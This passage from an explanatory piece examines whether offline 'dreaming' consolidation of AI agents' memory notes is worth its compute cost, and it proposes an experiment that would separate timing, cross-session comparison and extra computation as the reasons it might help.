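Users don't see the computation done during dreaming, but it still costs money. Anthropic's wiki saved about 20,000 tokens per question. If building it had required reading all 420 million tokens once, it would take 21,000 questions to save as many tokens as were read. If the agents had read only a tenth of the files, it would take 2,100 questions. Tokens processed during idle time may be cheaper, which would lower these figures, but writing the pages and updating them when the files change raises them.

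Training a consolidator also takes a lot of computation. Ye and colleagues trained theirs for 200 steps on eight high-end graphics processors. Each step produced 128 candidate sets of notes, and the program scored every set by running the agent on tasks. The same consolidator also worked in two environments it had never trained on, so a developer might be able to reuse one instead of training another.

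Supplying the whole history avoids the cost of revision, but *When Does Memory Help?* found that the best memory system for each type of task gave 2.7 to 3.9 times as much benefit per dollar. Searching a log is much cheaper than reading all of it, and is the fairer alternative to compare with dreaming.

### Timing, breadth or extra computation

Dreaming could help for three reasons: the consolidator works offline, compares several sessions, and uses more computation than a simpler system would. Most experiments change all three at once.

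Revising notes offline cannot in itself make the revisions better. A model with fixed weights that reads the same notes and logs will produce the same revisions, apart from random variation, whether it works overnight or while a user waits. Using idle time is less expensive and shortens users' waits, but the model has to guess what future tasks will require.

Ye and colleagues' results are consistent with this. They tested LightMem without its step for dividing material by topic, and ran its offline updates as often as Auto-Dreamer's. LightMem did no better on ScienceWorld than an agent with no memory. Some corrections don't need an offline pass. In *When Does Memory Help?*, systems that updated a fact as soon as a new one arrived succeeded on 70% to 100% of tasks involving changed facts, while retrieval by embedding succeeded on 30% to 95%.

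Some evidence suggests that comparing sessions helps. Auto-Dreamer did worse on ScienceWorld when it revised the notes after every session, even though it made ten times as many revisions. But the consolidator had trained on batches from several sessions, so it may have done worse simply because smaller batches were unfamiliar.

Extra computation is harder to rule out. Anthropic's wiki improved with more dreaming sessions, but more sessions also meant more computation and more files read. The search-only agent used more tokens per question and still scored lower, but that comparison omits the tokens spent building the wiki. If the wiki took 25 million tokens to build, a search-only agent with the same total budget could spend another million on each of the 25 questions.

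An experiment could separate these explanations by giving four versions of an agent the same model, the same logs and the same total number of tokens:

- **One session at a time:** a consolidator revises the notes after each session and sees only that session's log.
- **Ten sessions together:** it revises the notes after every ten sessions and sees all ten logs.
- **Ten sessions and the next task:** it sees the same ten logs, but works only once the next task has arrived and can read it.
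- **No revision:** the agent spends the tokens on searching the logs while it works.

The difference between the first two versions would measure how much comparing sessions helps. The difference between the second and third would measure the loss from running the consolidator before the task is known. The last version would show whether revising notes is a better use of computation than searching the logs.

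Kumar's results suggest that an agent that searches its own logs would be hard to beat. Such agents matched or beat specialised memory systems on the major benchmarks, and with a strong model, dreaming did no better than the logs. Those benchmarks mainly test recall of past events, which favours searching logs. Dreaming has a better chance of helping on tasks like ScienceWorld, where the agent needs a general rule that isn't stated in any single session.
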